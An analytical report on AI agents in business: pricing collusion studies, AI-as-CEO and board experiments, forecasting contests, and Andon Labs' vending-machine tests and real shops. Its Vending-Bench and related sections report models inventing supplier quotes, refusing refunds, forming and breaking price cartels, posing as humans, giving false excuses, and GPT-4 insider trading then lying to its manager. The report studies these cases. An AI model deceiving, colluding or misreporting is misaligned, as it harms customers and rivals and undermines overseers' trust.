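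For language models, the outcome depended on their setup. Models that chose a new price every period and saw the full history of their rival's prices kept prices high, even in this very competitive market. Models that saw only a summary of past results and updated their pricing plan every 25 or 50 periods moved towards the competitive price. Bichler and colleagues conclude that to judge a pricing agent, regulators would need to know what information it receives and how often it acts, as well as its instructions and underlying model.

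Most experiments also give every firm the same program, while real rivals may use different ones. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such differences matter, using versions of the open-weight language model DeepSeek-R1. In the table, a patient agent aims for long-term profit, and an impatient one aims mainly for immediate profit.

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
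|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one impatient agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in aims, data and type of program all weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Bichler and colleagues found that two language models with different setups could also keep prices high, so variety does not always protect customers. One model kept its price high while the other repeatedly undercut it slightly, and the first occasionally lowered its price for a short time to win back customers.

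These results suggest that high prices are most likely where two or three sellers use similar agents, pursue long-term profit and can see each other's prices. Many online markets have far more sellers, but local markets and markets for specialised products may not. Studies of fuel and rent pricing provide some evidence from real markets, though mostly about older software.

Keppo and colleagues also found that language models respond to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion. A firm could easily add such an instruction to its agent's prompt, but it has little reason to do so while high prices raise its profits.

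## Experiments with AI as chief executive or board

The case for delegating strategy to AI depends partly on whether AI makes better strategic decisions than people. Each big decision in a real company happens only once, so researchers have compared AI and people by giving them the same business game, board papers or start-ups to judge. AI has done well at judging and forecasting. Its results in long business games are mixed, and it sometimes does worse than a simple set of rules.

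### GPT-4o in a car-industry game

Between February and July 2024, researchers at Cambridge Judge Business School had 344 people run a simulated American car company. The players were students from Central and South Asian universities and senior executives at a South Asian bank. Each round represented one financial year. Players tried to raise the company's market value without a virtual board dismissing them. The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the game and compared its results with those of the two best students and two executives.

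*AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs* (Mudassir, Munir and colleagues, Harvard Business Review, 2024) reports that GPT-4o beat the top players on nearly every measure, including market share and profit, in a business game also played by students and executives. But the game included a shock modelled on Covid-19, in which demand and prices collapsed. GPT-4o had pursued growth and profit aggressively, and the virtual board dismissed it sooner than it dismissed the students, who had kept inventories low, avoided rigid contracts and expanded cautiously. The executives made the same mistake as GPT-4o and, according to TechSpot, lasted longer than it did but not as long as the students.

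Four people are enough to show that GPT-4o could compete with strong players, but too few to show that it was better than executives in general or worse at coping with shocks. The researchers picked the two students because they had done best, which makes their survival hard to interpret. If one in ten of the 344 players happened to be cautious enough to survive the shock, about 34 would have survived, and the two best students would probably have been among them even if their caution was luck. The executives were bankers, but the game was about making cars. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) notes that Mudassir founded the company that designed the game, so he had a commercial interest in it.

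GPT-4o is now several generations old, and the result is mainly of historical interest. It still illustrates a lasting problem, which is that a board judging GPT-4o by its results before the shock would have had good reason to keep it.

### Newer models in longer games

In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), Allen and McDonald tested 34 language models on a business school teaching game. The player runs a battery maker for eight years. An established battery brings in about 80% of revenue at first, but foreign competition cuts its sales around the fourth year. A newer technology needs several years of research before it sells well, after which its sales can grow very quickly. The player can't afford to develop both fully. Allen and McDonald changed the names of the company and its products so that the models could not just recall published advice on how to win.

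One experiment compared AI models with 249 MBA students who had played the same business game. Models from 2022 and 2023 did much worse than the average student. Several from late 2024 and early 2025 did better, led by OpenAI's o3-mini. But more advanced models from later in 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, fell below the student average. Models such as GPT-5 made high profits from the game's established battery but neglected the new one, even in a version in which players could not be fired.

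Part of this decline depends on how Allen and McDonald scored the runs. They rescaled total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new technology so that the best run on each measure got 1 and the worst got 0, then averaged the three scores. The table shows two invented companies.

| Strategy | Profit | Revenue | New technology | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the established battery | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.43 |
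| Invest in both | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.70 |

Owners who cared only about eight years of profit would prefer the first company, although its overall score is much lower. The models' instructions didn't specify which result mattered, so GPT-5 may have been worse at strategy or may have treated profit as the goal.

Allen and McDonald tested whether the models had misunderstood the goal by telling them to focus on the new technology. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved slightly but still did worse than the best older models did without that instruction, so a misunderstood goal explains only part of the gap. Models like o3-mini overinvested in the new technology, made losses and lost the job much earlier. A company could get a poor strategy from a good model by stressing one aim too strongly. The students also had the advantage of taking a course on this kind of dilemma.

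AI did less well in other games from 2026. *CEO Arena* (2026) tested eight language models and a program that follows fixed rules in 27 simulated markets, in each of which eight companies competed for 500 simulated days. The program came fourth, ahead of five of the models, and never went bankrupt. A company considering giving an AI authority over its operations should therefore compare the AI with simple rules as well as with its managers.

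*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) put AI agents in charge of a simulated company's finances, a task that rewards planning over many months. Two finance professionals, one with more than 8 years' experience and the other with more than 14, scored $152.2 million on average, and their company survived every run. The best agent, which ran on the small model Qwen3.5-9B, scored $78.8 million and survived in 80% of runs. Two people are a small sample, but the gap is large.

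All the models named here now have successors, but these are not necessarily better strategists. GPT-5 beat o3-mini on tests of science and conversation but not in Allen and McDonald's battery game.

### Six human boards and one AI board

Boards reach decisions through discussion, which a single-player game can't test. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* (Yakubovich, Shekshnia and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the business schools INSEAD and Wharton, compared six boards of human executives with one board of AI agents. All seven worked on the same business case with the same agenda. The AI directors followed standard board procedure and used a structured memory to keep track of the discussion.

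Independent experts and AI assessors then judged the boards on eight criteria, listed in *Aye, robot* (Stern, 2026): the quality of the decisions, how practical they were, collective learning, participation, use of facts, fairness, depth of discussion and the performance of the chair. The AI board did better than the human boards on almost all of them. Assessors found that the human boards went back and forth over their options, made little use of the briefing papers and rarely set concrete targets. The AI board quoted figures from the papers and reached clear decisions with next steps. It did worse on the informal and personal side of a board's work.

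The assessors judged how the boards discussed and decided, but nobody carried out the decisions to see which worked. Judging the discussion probably favoured the AI board, because speech reads badly in a transcript, while language models produce tidy prose. A human board may also leave a question open for a good reason, such as wanting to hear from a major customer first, and an assessor could easily mistake this for indecision. AI assessors might prefer text that resembles their own, although the human experts also favoured the AI board. The experiment covered only one AI board and one case, so it is hard to know how far the result applies to other boards.

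The finding about briefing papers is the most convincing, because part-time directors have little time to read and an AI can read hundreds of pages at once. It also casts some doubt on Ferreira and Li's assumption that a board gives a chief executive better advice than AI does. But a company can get good advice from an AI without giving it a vote. Most of the uses Shekshnia suggested to Stern are advisory. An AI could summarise the papers, work out alternatives to management's proposal, or point out that one director has not yet spoken.

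*When AI Gets a Board Seat* describes a year in which Stadler and Reeves brought AI into the executive team's meetings at a real company. They concluded that AI was valuable because it differs from people. They had no comparable team without AI, so their account can't show whether AI improved the company's decisions.

### Writing and judging business plans

Other studies test parts of a strategist's work. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, took ten business plans that entrepreneurs had submitted to a European start-up programme. They gave GPT-3.5 each entrepreneur's description of the problem and had it write the rest of the plan. To keep the comparison fair, they corrected the spelling and grammar in the entrepreneurs' versions. They asked 250 people with investment experience to rate the plans without telling them which ones AI had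 written.

The AI's plans scored slightly higher than the entrepreneurs', by 0.14 standard deviations, and evaluators were 5 percentage points more likely to recommend them for the programme. The whole advantage came from comparisons with the five entrepreneurs' plans that the programme had rejected, and the AI's plans did no better than the five it had accepted. The entrepreneurs had already found the problem to solve, which may be the hardest part of starting a business.

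In a second study, GPT-3.5 scored 138 plans from a start-up competition. Its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the average scores of the investors who had judged the competition, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation. The agreement between individual investors' scores was only 0.25, which implies that the average scores of two separate panels of four investors would have a correlation of about 0.57. GPT-3.5 therefore agreed with the panel nearly as well as a second panel would have.

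*Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions* (Doshi, Bell and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and expert rankings of two sets of 60 business models. Individual AI evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but combining many evaluations from different models and prompts produced rankings close to those of the experts. Asking an AI the same question 50 times also costs a company far less than assembling 50 experts.

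Agreement with experts is useful only if the experts are right. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tested this in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, using 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, so neither people nor AI could know the results. Language models and 346 managers recruited online compared every possible pair of projects and predicted which would raise more. Three investors with MBAs ranked the whole set.

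The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, put about 79% of pairs in the right order, compared with roughly 60% for the best person and 50% for guessing. Combining the judgments of people and AI did not improve on the best model. A company would have to choose a model before knowing which was best, but this matters less because several of the leading models did much better than any of the people.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the models that did worse than the average MBA student in the battery game. The two results are compatible, because predicting which project will raise more money is only one part of strategy. In the battery game, a player also has to set goals, divide a budget and deal with the consequences of earlier choices for years.

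Predictions about acquisitions are closer to the decisions that boards make. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Csaszar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the introduction to a special issue of *Strategy Science*, describes research by Kumar, Qu and Tong on how share prices react when companies announce acquisitions. Machine-learning models trained on past deals predicted these reactions well enough to outperform human decision-makers. But the reactions reflect what investors expect of a deal, and investors can be wrong.

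Strategists also reason by analogy, such as by asking whether a method that worked for airlines would work for hotels. The same introduction reports an experiment in which Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam compared people with eight language models. People often overlooked good analogies but rarely misapplied one. The models found nearly all the good ones but added many that did not fit. This suggests having the AI propose analogies and a person reject the bad ones.

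Cooperation between managers and AI does not always help. In an experiment by Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim, summarised in *Strategy Science March 2026 Special Issue* (2026), managers who used AI under time pressure made no better predictions. They considered more factors, but felt more overloaded and less responsible for the result.

### Forecasting contests

Strategy depends on forecasts of demand, prices, technology and law, and AI has recently caught up with some of the best human forecasters. The forecasting site Metaculus runs the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and AI systems. In September 2026 an AI system won for the first time and another came second, as AFP (October 2026) reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

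Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) reports a statistical tie on questions from May to August 2026, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026 but had been 20 points a year earlier.

These forecasting results are stronger evidence of AI's ability than any of the business games, because the questions concerned real events whose outcomes nobody knew. A company can reasonably use AI forecasts of interest rates or new regulations in its planning. But these questions have clear answers within months, and a forecast usually doesn't affect the event. Strategy requires forecasting what will happen if the company acts, including how its rivals will respond.

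Csaszar, Lee and colleagues separate four kinds of question that a strategist may have to answer. A retailer's versions might be:

- How fast will grocery spending in Poland grow?
- What will happen if we open more shops of the kind we already run?
- What would happen if we copied a subscription scheme from another industry?
- What new kind of business would solve a problem that no existing shop solves?

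Forecasting contests mostly test the first kind. Records of past openings can help with the second, but evidence gets scarcer further down the list. The retailer also never learns how the shops it decided against would have done. An AI could forecast Polish spending very well and still give poor advice on whether to enter Poland.

### Missing parts of the job

A chief executive has to persuade people as well as make decisions. In the battery game, research money goes wherever the player sends it. In a real company, the engineers who built the established battery might resist a plan to replace it, and the best of them might leave. An AI could therefore do better with a slightly worse plan that staff believed in than with an ideal plan that they carried out badly. The assessors thought the AI board lacked personal skills, which hints at a weakness in persuading people, but there were no staff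 they could ask about this.

Experiments also give the AI its information instead of making it find out for itself. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the difficulty of the real job, because its AI chief executive has to weigh conflicting advice from heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing, each with private knowledge. The five models tested nearly always produced workable plans, but were worst at judging how bold to be. Some followed one adviser or ignored earlier decisions. But the AI receives all the advisers' views in writing, whereas a real head of operations might hide a problem until someone visits the factory, and a supplier might reveal its troubles only over dinner.

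An AI chief executive bears no responsibility for its decisions. GPT-4o lost nothing when the virtual board dismissed it, whereas a human chief executive would lose salary and reputation. That risk can make people too cautious as well as more careful, so not facing it could sometimes be an advantage. But directors would have nobody to hold to account except themselves, which gives them a reason to keep the final say even if they believe the AI makes better decisions.

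The hardest thing to reproduce in an experiment is the time that strategy takes. Suppose people get 50% of a company's strategic decisions right and an AI gets 60%. Researchers would need about 390 decisions from each to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If a company makes four such decisions a year, comparing one AI-led company with one human-led company would take almost a century. A hundred companies of each kind could make enough decisions in a year, but researchers would then have to wait several more years to learn which ones were right, and by then companies would be using different models.

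Csaszar, Lee and colleagues expect companies to delegate decisions to AI first where they can measure performance, even if AI is capable of deeper reasoning elsewhere. They say the company must also be able to limit the damage from mistakes, state clearly what counts as success, and assign responsibility. Daily price changes can meet all four conditions. Buying a competitor meets few of them, since the company can't easily undo the purchase and may not know for years whether it was a mistake.

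## AI agents told to make a profit

AI agents that run simulated businesses for profit often refuse refunds, agree prices with rivals and invent quotes to bargain with suppliers. They don't need these tactics to succeed, because one of the most profitable models never lied. In real businesses, agents have mostly lost money, and people have done much of the work.

Most of this evidence comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run.

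### A year with a vending machine

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a language model gets $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco. It finds wholesalers online, bargains with them by email, moves deliveries from a storeroom to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the season, the weather and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model fails to pay this fee for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers overcharge, or promise one deal and deliver another. Reliable suppliers can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time.

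The model's score is its bank balance after one simulated year. Andon Labs tells the model that nothing else will be judged and that it should do whatever it takes to maximise the balance. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so the model has to keep track of its deals and plans for much longer than in an ordinary conversation.

Early models often lost track of what they were doing. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the first version of the test, describes a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't stock its machine, sent urgent emails to an executive team and announced it was closing the business. When the daily fees continued, it protested. The leading models now work steadily all year, and Andon Labs finds that they also get good prices from suppliers.

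By late September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance, at $15,515. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times as much. The estimate is a calculation of what good play would earn, so it doesn't show how an ordinary shopkeeper would do.

The balance also leaves out the cost of the AI. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts this at $810 a year for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol, whose balance averaged $14,428. After these costs, Astra's lead over Sol falls from about $1,090 to about $380.

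Newer models are not always better at running a business. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, ranked only twelfth in a test of running a vending machine for a year. The model recognised the test and remembered details of the paper about it. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and suspected that its trading partners were fake. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices.

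Simple programs are still hard to beat at some of this work. In *AutoVend* (2026), agents managed a network of vending machines and paid for every restocking visit. Four of the five agents did worse than a program that followed fixed stock-control rules. Most of the language models in CEO Arena also did worse than a rule-based rival.

### Price floors and broken truces

Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods and send money, but each is scored separately. Customers nearly always choose the cheapest option.

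In July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, competed in this version. Each knew its rivals were AI systems but saw them only under human names. The blogger Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of an episode in which all three were buying drinks for $1.50. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. After the others agreed, it immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

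Suppose customers buy 90 bottles a day, always from the cheapest seller. If all three agents charge $2.15, each sells 30 bottles and makes $19.50 a day. An agent that cuts its price to $2.14 sells all 90 and makes $57.60, until its rivals notice. The pricing programs in Calvano and colleagues' experiments learned to deter such cuts by punishing them, but a promise by email deters them only if the agents expect retaliation.

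Claude Opus 5 broke the most promises. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) counts 11 broken truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Opus 5 also made up competing quotes to bargain with suppliers. It recognised that fixing prices could break the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later proposed price floors and dividing products between the rivals.

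The agents could report each other to the management, but every report got the same automatic reply and no action was taken. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that it could ignore refund requests because there was no clear penalty. It refunded customers $8.54 in six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won. Sol's refunds averaged about $109 a run, which is small compared with its final balance of about $7,400, as reported by TechFeed. Opus 5 finished with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

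Andon Labs' leaderboard shows that Opus 5 averaged $11,182 when it ran a machine alone, the highest solo score at the time. TechRepublic mistakenly gives this figure as Opus 5's result in the contest, where it came second. The mistake makes Opus 5's broken agreements look like the source of a record profit, but it had no rivals to cheat in the solo runs.

TechFeed reports that, days before these results came out, Anthropic said Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings could be correct, because a model that rarely deceives people in ordinary use may still do so when it has a profit target and nobody enforces the rules. A firm should therefore test an agent in conditions similar to those it will work in.

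### Whether misconduct pays

In the April 2026 round, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 largely by charging less. GPT-5.5 quoted real prices to suppliers and refunded every customer who asked, while Opus 4.7 invented quotes and paid no refunds. Andon Labs' one mild concern about GPT-5.5 was that it took part in price cartels.

When each model ran a machine alone, Opus 4.7 made much more money than GPT-5.5. Low prices probably helped more in the contest because an agent there could lose nearly all its sales to a rival that charged less.

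Starting a cartel didn't guarantee a good result in other rounds either. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports five contests in which Claude Fable 5 was the only agent to propose fixing prices. It finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

The table gives the solo balances of seven models and what Andon Labs found about their conduct, both alone and in contests.

| Model | Average balance alone | Conduct |
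|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes, joined or proposed cartels in all six contests |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Invented quotes, paid no refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |
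| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices, paid refunds, joined some cartels |

The table shows no clear relationship between honesty and profit. But the models also differ in skill, so it can't show how much each would have made if it had behaved differently. A single lie can save a model money. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00, a discount it had requested but failed to get. The new supplier matched the false price, which would save $350 on 1,000 sodas.

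Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. The rule is sensible because models often misremember prices. It probably excludes some lies, but it makes the remaining examples more convincing.

An AI agent that behaves better can also perform worse. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 showed none of the deception seen in earlier Claude models, although it still fixed prices. It made much less money than Opus 4.7, sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, and accepted supplier prices roughly twice as high.

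Honesty is unlikely to be the main reason, since a model can refuse to lie and still notice a fraud. Opus 4.8 did much better when Andon Labs had it reason less before acting. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning filled the model's working memory, so the model had to replace older material with summaries more often and forgot more.

### The instruction, the training and the competition

Andon Labs' instruction to do whatever it takes makes the results harder to interpret. Players in a bluffing game are allowed to lie because everyone has agreed to it, and a model might reasonably read the instruction as similar permission. But the suppliers and customers in the simulation never agreed to such a game, and many people would run a pretend shop honestly even if only profit counted. Companies also set demanding profit targets for their staff without meaning to permit fraud.

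The models in the table all had the same goal, so the instruction can't explain why they behaved differently, but it may make all of them behave worse. Andon Labs could test this by running each model with and without that wording. Clear rules help in other settings. Keppo and colleagues found that language models respond to an instruction not to collude. TechRepublic cites a test of AI managers, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which an instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour in every model.

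An older experiment shows that a model can break rules for profit without such a sweeping instruction. *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes a simulation in which GPT-4 acted as a stock trader at a firm. The model's manager wrote that the firm was doing badly and needed better results, the model failed to find safe trades, and a colleague predicted a market downturn. Another colleague then passed on a secret tip about a merger and mentioned that management disapproved of insider trading (trading on confidential information).

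GPT-4 traded on the tip in about three-quarters of runs. In most of those runs, it then gave its manager a false reason for the trade, such as market trends, and it usually repeated the lie when the manager asked directly. It traded on the tip much less often when the researchers removed the pressure. These rates are too old to apply to current models, but the method is still useful because the researchers changed one part of the situation at a time.

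*Chat Bankman-Fried* (Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues, 2024) tested several models in the role of a financial firm's chief executive who could secretly use customers' money to cover the firm's debts. The models differed greatly in how often they misused the money. The study was not a replication of the insider-trading experiment, but its results also suggest that a model's training matters as well as the pressure it is under.

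Successive models from the same developer also behaved differently. Claude Opus 5 took part in cartels in all six of its contests, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, by contrast, was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. The tests were much the same, so the developers' changes to the models are the most likely explanation, though different opponents could account for some of the change in collusion.

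In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested the effect of training models to win sales. Two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, and simulated customers chose between competing pitches. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning pitches. In one set of results, sales rose by 6.3%, while deceptive marketing, such as claims that the product's description did not support, rose by 14% even though the models had been told to stay truthful.

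The customers in El and Zou's study were also language models, which may be easier or harder to fool than people. The 14% is a relative increase, so if 10 pitches in 100 had been deceptive before training, about 11 would be afterwards. But the same process could easily occur in a real business, because a company that trains its sales agent on whatever sells best will reinforce exaggeration wherever customers reward it, even if nobody there wants that.

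Direct competition explains less of the lying. Opus 5.5 invented its supplier's prices while running a machine with no rivals. Cartels and broken truces do require rivals. Competition could also matter indirectly, if companies choose or train their agents by comparing profits without checking how the agents earned them.

Many models also know or suspect that they are in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip paying refunds because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". In one run, it called price-fixing unethical even in a simulation, then considered presenting such an agreement as "market stabilization". Opus 4.8 sometimes turned down a cartel because it expected to be penalized in the simulation, not because it thought cartels were wrong. Such a model might behave better in a real shop, where real people would suffer, or worse if it expected nobody to check.

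Training best explains the differences between models, while the instruction to make a profit and the absence of penalties make misconduct more likely in all of them. A company controls the instruction and the penalties, so it can forbid false claims and pay someone to check a sample of the agent's emails. It can change the agent's training only by retraining the model or choosing a different one.

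### Fifteen online businesses with real money

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* had AI agents invent and run businesses that sold to real customers. It began on 30 November 2026 and lasted 77 hours, according to GSMinfo's *ШІ-моделі від OpenAI, Anthropic і Google запустили 15 бізнесів*, a Ukrainian news report. Three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. They had a bank account, a payment system, a browser, web hosting and access to Google's advertising service. They could not send unsolicited messages to potential customers and had to fulfil every order within a day.

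| Model | Orders | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, about $2,700 in total. GPT-6.2 Astra won without selling anything because it spent only about $65 per business on advertising, though an agent that did nothing would have beaten it. Claude Fable 5.2 was the best at finding customers, for services such as calls from an AI Santa and same-day funeral programmes, but its advertising cost more than it earned.

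Three days is too short to test profitability fairly, since even a good new business usually loses money while it finds its first customers. Andon Labs itself warns that five businesses per model are too few to rank the models.

The test is better evidence of how agents behave because it involved real people. The agents fulfilled all 12 paid orders. But Gemini 4 Neon advertised guaranteed delivery of Santa videos within 24 hours before it had hired an actor, and it twice posed as a person. Claude Fable 5.2 gave Google's support staff a made-up reason why it couldn't use a phone, though it later withdrew the claim. Each of these two agents also once hid from customers that it was an AI.

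GPT-6.2 Astra requested human help 21 times, while Gemini 4 Neon never did. Gemini also had the larger losses and the more serious misconduct, though a company that wants an agent to run a business unsupervised might prefer one that doesn't request help.

### Project Vend

Anthropic and Andon Labs began an earlier real-world trial, Project Vend, in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. An agent called Claudius, which ran on Anthropic's Claude, chose the stock for a small shop, found suppliers, set prices and answered customers on Slack. People restocked the shelves.

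In the first phase, the shop lost money. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that staff talked Claudius into steep discounts and that it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. It also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost about $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind.

In the second phase, described in December 2025, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools for tracking customers and costs. The shop expanded to other offices and had far fewer loss-making weeks. Anthropic thought one of the most useful changes was making Claudius follow a procedure of checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

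Anthropic also added an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to supervise Claudius. It helped less, because it approved customers' requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same family of models and probably shared a tendency to please. A company that has a second agent approve the first one's decisions could have the same problem.

Agents have more trouble with customers who want to exploit them than with friendly colleagues. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes how Wall Street Journal reporters bankrupted a similar machine by manipulating it into giving away its entire stock. A human shopkeeper can also be tricked, but would probably stop well before giving everything away.

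By August 2025, seven such machines were in the offices of AI companies and related businesses, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents made all the business decisions, and Andon Labs charged them a fee for help with orders and restocking. The agents were close to broad autonomy on the scale of delegation, but they ran a business that could lose only a few thousand dollars.

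### Andon Market

Andon Labs opened a real shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district in April 2026. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave the agent in charge, Luna, $100,000 and a payment card. Luna originally ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish report that draws on The New York Times.

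Luna has made more varied decisions than most AI agents in business. But *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a bzh.life article relaying a Bloomberg report, helps to show that people still do the physical work and carry the legal responsibility.

| Part of the business | What Luna did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Found, instructed and paid builders and painters | Signed the lease, obtained permits and did the building work |
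| Stock | Chose the products and prices | Opened the shop, filled the shelves and watched for theft |
| Staff | Wrote job adverts, held interviews and set shifts | Employed the staff legally and handled personnel matters |
| Money | Spent from its budget and applied for a loan | Put up the $100,000 |

Some of Luna's decisions were poor. It ordered too many scented candles, and the 1,000 toilet-seat covers it bought for the staff toilet ended up on sale in the shop. Errors in the staff rota closed the shop for several days. The goods have no price labels, so customers have to use a phone to ask Luna the price. During interviews, it didn't always tell candidates that it was an AI.

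The shop lost about $13,000 in its early period. Luna calculated that the shop needed about $500 a day in sales to break even, which looks too low. Rent is about $250 a day, and one worker for eight hours at $23 an hour, the middle of the shop's pay range, costs another $184. That leaves $66 a day for stock. If goods cost half their selling price, the shop would need about $870 a day in sales, before any other expenses.

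Sales do not seem to have recovered. Slashdot relays SFGate's account of a visit in September 2026, which describes a shop with no customers that was losing money fast. The rent over three years comes to $270,000, more than twice the original budget.

In August 2026, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written and acted only after a reminder. The forgotten policy is worrying because staff can't rely on rules that their manager applies only when reminded. The dismissal itself is not alarming, since a human manager might well have acted sooner.

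Luna had actual authority over the dismissal, but Andon Labs was the legal employer and could have refused to carry it out. The case shows that one company was willing to let an AI decide who kept a job when the company had only a few employees and could watch closely, but not that a larger company would do the same.

### The Stockholm café and Skyfall AI

Andon Labs also has a café in Stockholm managed by an AI called Mona. Distill Intelligence, which compiles automated summaries of company news, credits Mona with 44,000 kronor in sales and some business deals. Mona accepted a loss on one event in return for publicity. The sales figure doesn't account for rent, wages or ingredients, so it can't show whether the café makes money.

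Skyfall AI, another start-up, plans to buy an existing company and have an AI run it. This could be a more informative test than a new shop, because the company's accounts would allow a comparison of its results before and after the AI took over. If profits had been steady at $1 million a year and then fell to $600,000, the AI would be an obvious possible cause. Researchers would still need to look at similar companies, since a recession could cause the same fall. The plan does not yet provide any evidence about how well an AI can run a company.

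### Who gains from the publicity

Andon Labs benefits from attention whether its agents succeed or fail. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for Andon Market beyond marketing the company. The company's founders told Observer that they wanted to find out what AI managers can and can't do before such managers become common. The shop can serve both purposes. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, co-founder Petersson (2026) explains how records from the shops and cafés can become new tests of AI, which are the company's main business.

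Companies also benefit when their models do well. OpenAI's Sam Altman publicised GPT-5.5's victory over Opus 4.7, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). But Anthropic published Claudius's failures in Project Vend, which makes its account more credible, although an amusing failure is also good publicity for an AI company.

These interests affect which episodes become famous more than they affect the scores. An agent that undercuts its partners by one cent makes a better story than one that orders the right number of drinks for a year, so readers who know only the press coverage probably overestimate how much of an agent's profit comes from cheating.

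## Trading by language-model agents

In the most detailed record so far of trading by AI agents, which follows thousands of them over six months, most lost money. Trading still seems to suit an agent better than running a shop, because nobody has to fill shelves or sign a lease, and the profit or loss on each trade is soon known. Several brokers now let small investors hand their trading to an agent, while some of the largest banks and hedge funds reportedly still leave trading decisions to people.

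### Two fleets of agents

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two groups of trading agents set up by members of the public. In the first, owners funded 3,505 accounts with real ether, a cryptocurrency. For 21 days in February and March 2026, the agent in each account decided about every five minutes whether to buy, sell or wait. It could trade 12 memecoins, which are tokens with no business behind them and whose prices depend mostly on attention. Every agent ran on the model Qwen3-235B.

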